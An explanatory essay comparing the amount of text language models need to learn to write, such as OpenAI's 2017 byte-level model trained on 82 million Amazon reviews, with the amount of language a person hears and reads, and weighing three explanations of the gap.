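# How much text a language model needs to learn to write in one domain, compared with a person

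## What is counted when a model learns to write from text

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Systems such as ChatGPT use these estimates to write, choosing one likely piece of text after another. The program learns to make the estimates from a large amount of text written by people. A learner has high sample efficiency if it reaches a given level of performance with little data, and by most measures people are far more sample-efficient than models. Product reviews are a convenient test case because they are short, plentiful and fairly predictable. In 2017 a model learned to write them from 82 million Amazon reviews, while a person can write a passable one after reading a few. These two numbers are not directly comparable, because they do not count the same thing.

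### How a model learns to write

A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training then runs through a body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next item. An item is either a byte (in English, one letter, space or punctuation mark) or a token (usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed list of 100,000 or more). The training program compares the prediction with the actual next item. In a procedure called gradient descent, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made that item more probable, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. In practice each round of adjustments, called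 a step, averages over many predictions. GPT-Neo, a small open model, was trained on 300 billion tokens in 572,300 steps, or about half a million tokens per step.

Suppose a half-trained model gives the following probabilities to each correct next token in the review "The blender died after a week." The numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
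|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| blender | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| died | 1/64 | 6 |
| after | 1/4 | 2 |
| a | 1/4 | 2 |
| week | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | about 1/134,000,000 | 27 |

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability the model gave it, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. "Blender" has a loss of ten bits because a review can be about almost anything. Once the text reaches "after a", few continuations are plausible, so "week" has a loss of only three bits.

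Dividing 27 bits by seven tokens gives a loss of 3.86 bits per token. Perplexity expresses the same thing differently: it is 2 raised to that power, here about 14.5, which means that the predictions were on average as uncertain as a fair draw among 14 or 15 tokens. The sentence also takes up 30 bytes, counting spaces and the full stop, so the loss is 0.9 bits per byte. Bits per byte is the fairer measure for comparing two models. A model that cuts text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, and its loss per token goes up even if it predicts the text equally well. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and their unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits.)

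Suppose gradient descent raises the probability of "died" after "The blender" from 1/64 to 1/32. The loss on the sentence falls from 27 bits to 26. Probabilities must add up to one, so "is", "works" and all the other continuations together lose the 1/64 that "died" gained.

The model writes by predicting tokens as it does in training, but without being corrected. It computes probabilities for the first token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then adds that token to the text so far and predicts the next one. Because the draws are random, the same model can write a different review each time.

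A low loss on the training text proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise that text. Researchers therefore measure the loss on text held out from training. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. With more epochs, the training loss keeps falling, but the held-out loss usually starts to rise at some point, which is called overfitting. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) trained small models on 24 million words of conversation with children for twenty epochs and took the measurements from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss.

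### All the text, the domain text and the examples

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. A model first learns to predict general text, which is called pretraining, and is then trained further for a particular application, which is called fine-tuning. A user can also skip fine-tuning and put a few examples of the task into the prompt. The model then follows the pattern of the examples without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

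How much text a model needs to write reviews depends on whether we count all the text it was trained on, only the domain text (here, the reviews), or only the examples someone supplies at the time of use. The 2017 model was trained only on reviews, so all its text was domain text. Its 82 million reviews come to about 6.6 billion words, assuming 80 words each. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on trillions of words, an unknown share of them from reviews. Someone who wants kitchenware reviews in a certain style could then fine-tune it on a few thousand examples, or paste five into the prompt.

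The same ambiguity applies to people. Someone who writes a decent review after reading three has used three examples, but may have come across a few hundred reviews while shopping and has heard or read about a hundred million words of language. Comparing three reviews with 82 million sets a person's examples against a model's total. In total, the 2017 model was trained on a few dozen times as much language as an adult has heard or read. A current model with five reviews in its prompt has roughly as many examples as the person.

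The amount of text a model trains on depends on whether repeated passes are counted. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart with figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts unique data points, so a second pass over the same text adds nothing. The uncounted repetition can be large. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best model on 100 million words or fewer, on the idea that a child learns language from about that many. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, report that the version of LTG-BERT trained on the contest's text went through 1,500 epochs, or passes through the text. On a corpus of 100 million words, that is 150 billion words of exposure. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) objects even to ten epochs on 100 million words, because they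 give a model an advantage over an infant, who hears everything once. The organisers have limited entrants to ten epochs since the contest's third edition, which still allows a billion words of exposure from a corpus about the size of a child's.

### Bytes, tokens and words

Different sources report corpus sizes in bytes, tokens or words. In ordinary English, a token is about three quarters of a word. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, compares tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) on two million characters of English Wikipedia. Four widely used ones average between 4.5 and 4.7 bytes per token. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about six bytes per word, including the space. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses 0.24 tokens per byte for prose, or 4.2 bytes per token. A gigabyte of English is therefore about 210 to 240 million tokens, or 160 to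 180 million words.

These rates vary with the tokenizer and the text. Motif's tokenizer averages 5.68 bytes per token in English because it can merge common pairs such as "of the" into one token. Its developers estimate that Motif's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the other tokenizers they tested. But the 24 million words of transcribed talk with children in Frank's experiment became about 47 million tokens, nearly two per word. An error of a fifth is normal when converting the size of a large corpus, and the error can be much larger for unusual text.

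### How many words people hear and read

Researchers estimate how much language a person encounters in a lifetime by extrapolating from a sample of recordings. The usual figure of 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13 is a rounded-up upper limit. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) multiplies 2 to 7 million words a year by twelve to get 24 to 84 million, then rounds up to set the size of the contest's corpus. Wilcox and colleagues put the amount at under 100 million words at the onset of adolescence, and Trhlik and colleagues at about 100 million by 13, but all three papers cite the same study, so they don't confirm the figure independently.

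That study covered 329 American families with children under four. The children wore a small recorder for twelve hours at a time, and software estimated that adults spoke about 12,300 words near them each day, or 4.5 million a year. The count leaves out television, other children's speech and everything a person reads. Extending it to age 12 assumes that a schoolchild hears as much adult speech each day as a toddler.

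Other estimates multiply an hourly rate by waking hours. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) gives a cautious estimate and a middling one. Frank's 2026 paper uses hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a round number for all the words a person hears and sees.

| Estimate | Words an hour | Hours a day | Up to age | Total words |
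|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, cautious | 600 | 8 | 18 | 32 million |
| The same, middling | 1,800 | 12 | 18 | 142 million |
| Frank, 2026 | 1,537 | 12 | 12 | 81 million |
| Patel | 2,000 | about 15 | 18 | 200 million |

Frank's rate works out to 561,000 words a month. Separate recordings showed no clear change in the rate between 8 and 36 months, and the total of 81 million is based on the rate staying the same for another nine years. Patel gives only the rate and the total, which are consistent if the person takes in language for about 15 hours a day. Patel also counts each word as one token. At the usual conversion, 200 million words would be closer to 270 million tokens, but that correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the hourly rate.

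The hourly rate is very uncertain. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews earlier studies, whose averages range from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) combined four studies that variously reported words, utterances or hours, and converted between them using assumptions such as a word lasting 400 milliseconds. The paper recommends taking the results "with a large grain of salt".

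Children also differ widely in how many words they hear. *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* reports that 88 infants heard an average of 15,152 adult words in twelve hours, but one heard 2,720 and another 37,599. Each infant was recorded only once, so part of that spread comes from quiet and noisy days. Frank's 2026 estimate of the lasting difference is smaller, with a child one standard deviation above the middle hearing 1.71 times as much as the middle child. By age 12, that child would have heard about 138 million words, and a child one standard deviation below the middle about 47 million.

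Reading widens the range again. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that someone who grows up with little talk and does not read takes in 30 million words by age 20, while someone who reads two or three books a week for much of their youth takes in 400 million. The bottom of that range is more informative than the average about how much language a person *needs*, because, as Frank points out, a child who hears far less than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

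### How much text current models read

Counts for models are more exact, where developers publish them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, which other papers round to 15 trillion. Roughly half of those tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages. Its predecessor, Llama 2 (2023), was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. Newer open models were trained on more. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* used 33 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). These figures cover pretraining only. DeepSeek, for example, then fine-tuned its model and trained it further by trial and error on scored tasks, and the 33 trillion does not include that text.

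Leading American companies generally keep their token counts secret. Patel estimates, without giving a source, that frontier models (the most capable models of 2026) were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Tens of trillions is easy to believe, given how much the open models were trained on, but hundreds of trillions is a guess.

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is some 117,000 times the BabyLM figure of 100 million words. Trhlik and colleagues describe the difference as three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the two numbers they give, 15 trillion tokens and 100 million words, differ by five orders. With Frank's range of 30 to 400 million words by age 20, the ratio is between about 29,000 and 390,000. Patel's "close to a million fold" would require a model trained on some 200 trillion tokens, and no developer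 has published a figure near that. If we count only the general-knowledge half of Llama's corpus and compare it with the top of Frank's range, the ratio is still almost 15,000, and any explanation of the gap, whether it appeals to evolution, the senses or conversation, must account for at least that much.

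## The model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), at OpenAI, wanted to build a program that could tell praise from complaint. Earlier researchers had trained models on novels and tested them on reviews of consumer goods, with weak results. Radford and colleagues suspected that those models had seen the wrong kind of text, so they trained one to predict a very large body of reviews, one byte at a time. Its ability to write reviews was a by-product, and they were not trying to find out how many reviews a model needs.

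### The reviews and the training run

The reviews came from a collection by Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. According to McAuley's *Amazon product data*, it contains 142.8 million reviews from May 1996 to July 2014. Removing duplicates left just over 82 million, or 38 billion bytes. Radford and colleagues split these into 1,000 equal parts and kept two out of training, one for checking progress and one for the final test.

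The network has a single layer of 4,096 units and about as many parameters as there were reviews. Wolfram's download page for the trained model, *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, lists 86,245,112 parameters. DeepSeek's larger 2026 model has more than 18,000 times as many.

Training made one pass through the reviews. Each step used 128 stretches of 256 bytes, so the pass took a little over a million steps. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that four graphics processors together handled 12,500 bytes a second. At that speed, the 38 billion bytes of reviews take 35 days, which agrees with the reported training time of about a month.

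The finished model had a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would have a loss of 8. A loss of 1.12 is a perplexity of about two per byte, which is low partly because much of the text is easy to predict. After "blende", for example, the next letter is nearly always "r". Over a word of six bytes, counting the space, the loss adds up to 6.7 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about 105 equally likely words.

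The trained model takes up 345 megabytes, less than a hundredth the size of the reviews. It could have stored at most a small part of them word for word, so most of what it learned must be patterns that many reviews share.

### How the network carries its state from byte to byte

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can access the earlier text directly each time they make a prediction. The 2017 model is a recurrent network, an older design that can't do this. Anything it retains from the start of a review must be in its state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after every byte. Each of the 4,096 units contributes to the state an internal value, which can last for a long time, and an output, which the rest of the network uses.

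The exact design is a multiplicative LSTM (the letters stand for long short-term memory), which Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced the year before. Suppose the network has processed "The blender die" and the next byte is "d". The update has five steps:

1. The network mixes the 4,096 old outputs into 4,096 new numbers, and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the byte. Every possible byte has its own list of factors, so the same state develops differently after a "d" than after a "t".
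2. From these products and the byte itself, the network computes four numbers for each unit: a candidate value between −1 and 1, and three "gates" between 0 and 1.
3. The unit's new internal value is (forget gate × old internal value) + (input gate × candidate value).
4. The unit's new output is the output gate × tanh(new internal value), where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
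5. From all 4,096 outputs, the network computes a probability for each possible next byte.

In an invented example, a unit's internal value is 0.60 before the "d" of "died". If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.8 and the candidate −0.95, the new internal value is 0.54 − 0.76 = −0.22. If the forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the −0.22 lasts almost unchanged through the sentences that follow and can still affect predictions there. The forget gate has to be very close to 1 for this to happen. At 0.99, less than 1% of a value is left after 463 bytes, the length of an average review in this corpus, while at 0.999, 63% is left.

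Step 1 needs a weight for every pair of units, and so does computing each of the four numbers in step 2. These five tables of 4,096 × 4,096 weights contain 84 million of the model's 86 million parameters.

Krause and colleagues designed the byte-specific factors to help a network recover from surprising characters. On text mostly from Wikipedia, their network and a two-layer LSTM predicted the most surprising characters about equally badly, but on the character right after one, their network's loss was 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for the LSTM. Radford and colleagues chose the design because it learned faster, both per byte of text and per hour, than an ordinary LSTM with the same number of units. This is the only comparison in their paper that bears on sample efficiency, and it shows that the amount of text a model needs depends on how the model is built.

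### How the reviews compare with a person's reading

The 82 million reviews total 38 billion bytes, or about 463 bytes each. At six bytes a word, that is 77 words per review and 6.3 billion words in all. *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modern tokenizer split the same generation of McAuley's data into 9.1 billion tokens, or about 6.8 billion words. The model therefore processed 60 to 70 times the 100 million words a person is usually assumed to encounter in childhood.

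The difference is much larger if we count only reviews. Someone who reads one review a day for 50 years reads about 18,000, and the model processed about 4,500 times as many. Reading all 82 million at 250 words a minute would take a person about 50 years without stopping.

The ratio of 60 or 70 is the fairer one for a model that starts from random parameters. The model had to learn spelling, grammar and basic facts, such as that blenders have motors, from the reviews alone, while a person has learned all of these elsewhere before reading a first review. By that count, the 2017 model is far closer to a person than Llama 3.1, which has a ratio of at least 15,000 but writes far better.

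The number of reviews is a poor measure of text in any case, because reviews have been getting shorter. Hou and colleagues also released a much larger collection, Amazon Reviews 2023, and counted the tokens in each version:

| Version | Reviews | Tokens of review text | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34.7 million | 5.9 billion | 170 |
| 2014 | 82.5 million | 9.1 billion | 110 |
| 2018 | 233.1 million | 15.7 billion | 67 |
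| 2023 | 571.5 million | 30.1 billion | 53 |

The 2023 version of the Amazon review collection has seven times as many reviews as the 2014 version but only 3.3 times as much text. That text would make up 0.2% of Llama 3.1's training text. Hou and colleagues built the collection to test how well language models represent products for recommendation and search, so it provides no new evidence on how many reviews a model needs to learn to write one.

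### The unit that tracks praise and complaint

To test whether the network could distinguish good reviews from bad, Radford and colleagues ran reviews through it and recorded its 4,096 internal values at the end of each. They then trained a simple classifier, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, on reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. They used labels only in this step. They also applied an L1 penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful values to zero during training.

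OpenAI reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them provided most of the signal. Its value changed as the network processed a review, most sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the full stop.

On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, a simple cut-off on this one unit classified 92.30% of reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised that to 92.88%, still below the best result at the time, 94.09%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the classifier using all the units reached 91.8%. This beat the previous record of 90.2%, set by averaging the predictions of 30 models.

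The model also needed few labels. With 11 labelled sentences it matched an older network trained on 6,920, and with 232 it matched the ensemble. But it had processed 82 million reviews before it got those labels.

Radford and colleagues consider it an open question why predicting bytes produces such a unit. Their best guess is that sentiment helps prediction. In a complaint, "returned" is a more likely word than "recommend", so a network that tracks tone has a lower loss. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), a version of the paper submitted to a conference, reports a similar result for a second model, trained with nearly the same settings, whose best unit scored 92.42% on IMDB.

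Radford and colleagues concluded that nearly everything the model retained about sentiment was in that single unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers on the same network's values, with and without the unit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test set | All 4,096 units | Without the sentiment unit | The sentiment unit alone |
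|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Short film reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit made almost no difference. Keeping only that unit lowered the score by about three points on the short texts and by less than one on IMDB, the only dataset for which Radford and colleagues published a single-unit score. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random 1,000 times, and most of these draws scored higher than the sentiment unit on the Treebank. The network therefore stores information about sentiment in many places, and the 2017 conclusion was too strong.

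Donnelly and Roegiest's test has its own limit, though, because they removed the unit only from the classifier's input. The unit kept working inside the network, where its output feeds every other unit at every byte, so the other units may carry copies of its signal. Their result shows that a classifier can work without the unit, but the network itself might need it.

Work on newer models is consistent with information being spread across many units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of these models. A direction here is a weighted sum over many units, so no single unit has to represent sentiment alone.

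### What the model wrote

Radford and colleagues also held the sentiment unit's value at +1 or −1 while the model generated text, and the reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative. Because changing the unit changed the output, this is better evidence than any classifier score that the network uses the unit. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used the same method.

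The better samples would pass for human reviews on a shopping site. One of the positive ones begins "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape", with an apostrophe error that many human reviewers make. In a negative one, the package "was blank and has no barcode". Other samples are incoherent. A positive review of a weapon's appearance ends with "A must watch for any man who love Chess!", and a negative review includes the sentence "Straight high sticks at the end."

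Some of the negative samples also open with praise, such as "Great little item" or "great product but no seller". According to the conference version, this may be because the training corpus had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Radford and colleagues rated the samples as high quality for a model that works byte by byte, and added the modest claim that they "often include valid sentences". They didn't test the samples on readers. Several of the samples don't stay on one product from beginning to end, as a passable review by a person does. The samples therefore don't support the usual comparison, which assumes that a model trained on 82 million reviews writes as well as a person who has read a few.

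### Where the model did badly

The model did worse on text that was longer than a sentence or not about products. Radford and colleagues used a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, which cover businesses such as restaurants. On these reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and 10,000 times as many labels added little more than one percentage point. With every label, a classifier using the model reached 95.22%. A linear classifier that only checks which of the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words appear in a review reached 95.64% without a language model.

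Radford and colleagues give several likely reasons. Hospitality and atmosphere matter in Yelp reviews but hardly come up in product reviews. A simple classifier on top of a fixed network also stops improving after a certain number of labels. And the network's final state mostly reflects the last few sentences of a long review.

Donnelly and Roegiest confirmed how much a text's ending affects its classification by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Adding one word barely changed accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten lowered it to 50.3%. Averaging the model's state over the whole text, instead of taking it at the end, nearly eliminated this effect but lowered accuracy on the unaltered short texts.

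The model did even worse on text other than reviews. One test used descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and the model had to score how closely two of them were related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human judgements, against 0.858 for an older model trained on books. Even the good results on product reviews call for some caution, because the customer-review test came from Amazon and almost certainly overlapped with the training text.

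Radford and colleagues concluded that a model needs training text close to its task. They wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review. Yet Radford's next model, GPT-1, learned from 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance and fantasy, and was then fine-tuned on smaller sets of other text, according to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). General pretraining followed by fine-tuning has since become the normal way to label sentiment too. Models about the size of the 2017 one still do much of the routine work in filters and search engines, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Pretrained Encoders* describes, but their training starts with general text.

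### Whether it needed 82 million reviews

Every result Radford and colleagues report comes from a model trained in one pass through the same 82 million reviews. They varied the number of labels, from about ten to hundreds of thousands, but not the amount of training text. The 82 million reviews were enough to produce the samples above, though 8 million might also have been enough.

Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, repeated the run on the same reviews at the chip maker NVIDIA, using 128 processors to complete three passes in about four hours. To keep that many processors busy, they averaged each step over 256 times as much text, which meant far fewer steps per pass. The loss was 1.218 bits per byte after one pass. Even after three passes it was 1.132, slightly worse than the original run's loss after one.

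Puri and colleagues got better results with a larger network, which had 8,192 units and about four times the parameters. It reached 1.038 bits per byte, and 93.8% on the Treebank. OpenAI got a similar gain without adding parameters, by leaving out most of the possible connections between units. *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* describes networks built this way, with nearly 20,000 units and about 100 million parameters. Their loss was 1.048, against 1.059 for a fully connected network of equal size, and their error on IMDB was 5.01%, against 7.12% for the 2017 model.

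The 2017 model could have learned more from its 82 million reviews. A better network could presumably have reached the same 1.12 with fewer reviews, but none of these experiments measured how many fewer.

The original run doesn't show how well the model would have done with fewer reviews, even though its loss was recorded throughout. Training adjusted the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts, on a schedule that reached zero only at the end of the pass through the data. A tenth of the way through, the adjustments were still large, and the loss was probably higher than a run planned for 8 million reviews would have reached. Finding out would require training the same network from scratch on smaller samples. A hundredth of the reviews comes to about 65 million words, which is less than the usual estimate of what a child hears by the age of 12.

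## Three explanations of why models need so much more text than people

By the most cautious count, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15,000 times as many words as a person takes in. Researchers explain this gap in three ways. Some think the extra text is worth using for what it yields. Others conclude that people have a better way of learning, which nobody has yet built into a machine. Others think the comparison is unfair because people start with knowledge that a word count leaves out. These explanations are partly compatible. Patel, for instance, accepts that the extra text is worth using but still argues that people have a better way of learning.

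### A cost that pays for itself

A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that developers spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even absurdly wasteful training can be profitable. If a training run costs a billion dollars and people use the model ten billion times, training adds ten cents to each use. A person's education benefits only one writer, who can write one thing at a time. That writer would need about 91,000 years to read the 12 trillion words in Llama 3.1's training text at 250 words a minute, while a data centre can process them in months.

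The results of adding text are also predictable. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, predict how far the loss will fall as a model and its training text grow. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who built the 2017 review model, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that companies love this because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He contrasted it with paying researchers to look for new ideas, which may yield nothing.

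While developers were scaling up, text was plentiful and computing power was scarce. Under those conditions, a developer usually gains more by adding new text than by getting the model to learn more from each page. The size of a training corpus, such as the 82 million reviews, therefore reflects what was convenient, and a much smaller corpus might have been enough.

Patel replies that this works for common tasks but may fail for unusual ones. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, even for skills as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Companies can't prepare examples of problems nobody has foreseen, and Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such problems every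 day. Sutskever adds that the supply of text is finite, and doubts that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything.

Neither objection matters much for product reviews, because people have already written hundreds of millions of them. But the argument from cost explains only why developers accept the gap, not why people need so little text.

### A better way of learning

Patel believes people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". A scaling curve shows how a learner's loss falls as it gets more text. Developers can lower a model's loss by adding text, which moves it along its curve, or by making the model larger. But Patel calculates that even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed only about tenfold. If so, current methods can't match human ability with as little text as people need, however large the model.

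The usual objection is that evolution did our pretraining over billions of years, but Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter has only four possible values and fits in two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gets by counting each letter as a byte. DeepSeek's larger 2026 model takes up 1.6 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte, over 2,000 times as much. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. It has room for the 2017 review model, which takes up 345 megabytes, but not for a model close to the size of current ones.

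This means evolution can't have given people ready-made knowledge on the scale of a modern model, but it could still have given them a better learning method, which might take up very little space. Patel suggests that it did. On this account, evolution determined how the brain learns and what it tries to get better at, and each person acquires the knowledge within a lifetime.

Sutskever makes a related argument by comparing old skills with recent ones. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have helped us greatly with these skills. Sutskever recalls being able, at the age of five, to recognise cars well enough for driving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, although these skills are recent. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning than models do, and told Patel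 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever means that practice on one task helps a model too little on others. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. A classmate who also did well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

Sutskever claims to have ideas about the missing principle but declined to explain them, so nobody can check them. He does describe one likely ingredient in the interview, a value function, which is a running sense of how well things are going. A writer who notices halfway through a review that it has become a rant can learn from that at once, while a model trained by scoring finished work gets no signal until the end. But Sutskever thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

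Sutskever puts language on the same list as mathematics and programming, and I think the argument is weaker there.

People have been speaking for far longer than they have been programming. Languages also change as each generation learns them, and forms that children find hard tend to disappear, so English has had a long time to adapt to human learners but not to transformers. This fit between language and learner could explain why people learn language quickly, as could a better general method of learning.

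Patel's second answer to the argument from evolution is that even if evolution explains why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, it doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so many examples of each further skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. People who consider the comparison unfair reply that a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, or use a new programming tool after processing the manual once. Both observations are right, but they concern different kinds of learning. In-context learning is fast, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Patel is describing what it takes to train a lasting skill into the parameters.

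Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, goes further than Patel. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is about a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within months or less. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. Byrnes bases this guess mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

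Byrnes's best argument about data compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager learns in about thirty hours, while Waymo and Tesla have used many lifetimes of driving. Byrnes accepts that this is a poor comparison, because the teenager has also had years of other experience. He proposes a fairer one, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading before it gets thirty hours in a car. According to Byrnes, no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, and if one could, the car companies would have taken that much easier route.

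One reply is that such a model would be too big for a car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has 100 trillion or more connections between neurons. Byrnes doesn't accept that size is the obstacle. The equivalent experiment for writing avoids the problem because the model can run in a data centre. Researchers would train it on the hundred million words a child encounters, then on a few reviews, and see what it writes.

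Size might also explain the gap without any new learning principle. The essayist Gwern (2024) proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the brain is an enormous network trained on a small, varied set of data, with large adjustments at each step. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly for a long time, but would eventually generalise much better than current models. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right and suggests testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. Byrnes finds the comparison with a gigantic language model coherent but thinks it is wrong, because people keep learning all their lives and plan using a model of the world, and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

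### An unfair comparison

A person reading their first product review, of a blender for example, already knows the language, has probably used a blender, and understands why someone would be annoyed when it breaks. A network with random parameters has none of this knowledge. Statisticians call what a learner assumes before seeing the data a prior. A learner with a good prior needs just a few examples, because it only has to learn the details from them.

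In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much priors help people play a simple video game, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids monsters and fetches a key. Each altered version removed one kind of familiar cue. One replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others used patterned backgrounds to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that worked alike look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled the wrong way. Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main object cues together, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many memorised sequences of moves.

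Dubey and colleagues also used a smaller game of the same type to test a program that learns by seeking out surprising situations. Hiding what objects were or what they were for made almost no difference to the program, because it had no prior knowledge of either. It learned more slowly when objects that worked the same way no longer looked the same.

The tenfold slowdown probably understates the value of priors, because the players kept many of them. They could still see, steer and expect objects to stay where they were. But the experiment doesn't separate evolved priors from learned ones, such as the knowledge that keys open doors.

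Learned knowledge explains why a person needs only a few reviews. It explains much less of the gap in total text, because a count of every word a person has heard or read already includes the words that person learned from. Any prior knowledge that explains the remaining factor of 15,000 must have come from evolution or the senses, rather than from language.

Some of that factor may also come from models learning things that people never learn. Llama 3.1 can write about chemistry, tax law and kitchenware in several languages, which no teenager can do. Sutskever agrees that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model, but says the teenager understands what they do know more deeply. Models also learn to predict the next token much better than people can, a skill that no reviewer needs. Nobody has measured how much less text a model would need if it only had to know what one person knows.

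#### What the senses add

Children hear words while looking at things, touching them and watching what other people do. A child who hears "zebra" at the zoo already knows what an animal is and only has to learn the name of a new one. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words around it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in 1.15 petabytes of data through the eyes. He assumed 2 million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours. He compared this with 20 terabytes for a model's training text, so by his estimate the child has taken in 57 times as much data.

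LeCun's rate is probably too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 *bits* a second per fibre, an eighth of his figure. With a million fibres per eye, and only a fifth added for the second eye because it sees nearly the same scene, the total is 1.5 megabytes a second, or 300 terabytes over the 200 million seconds a child is awake by age 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 20 terabytes of information at four bits per token, so the child still receives 15 times as much.

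Patel's own estimate of everything a person senses before adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, or less than half a terabyte at four bits per token. This is at least 600 times smaller than the other estimate, presumably because the two allow differently for repetition, such as the similarity between one second of looking at a kitchen and the next.

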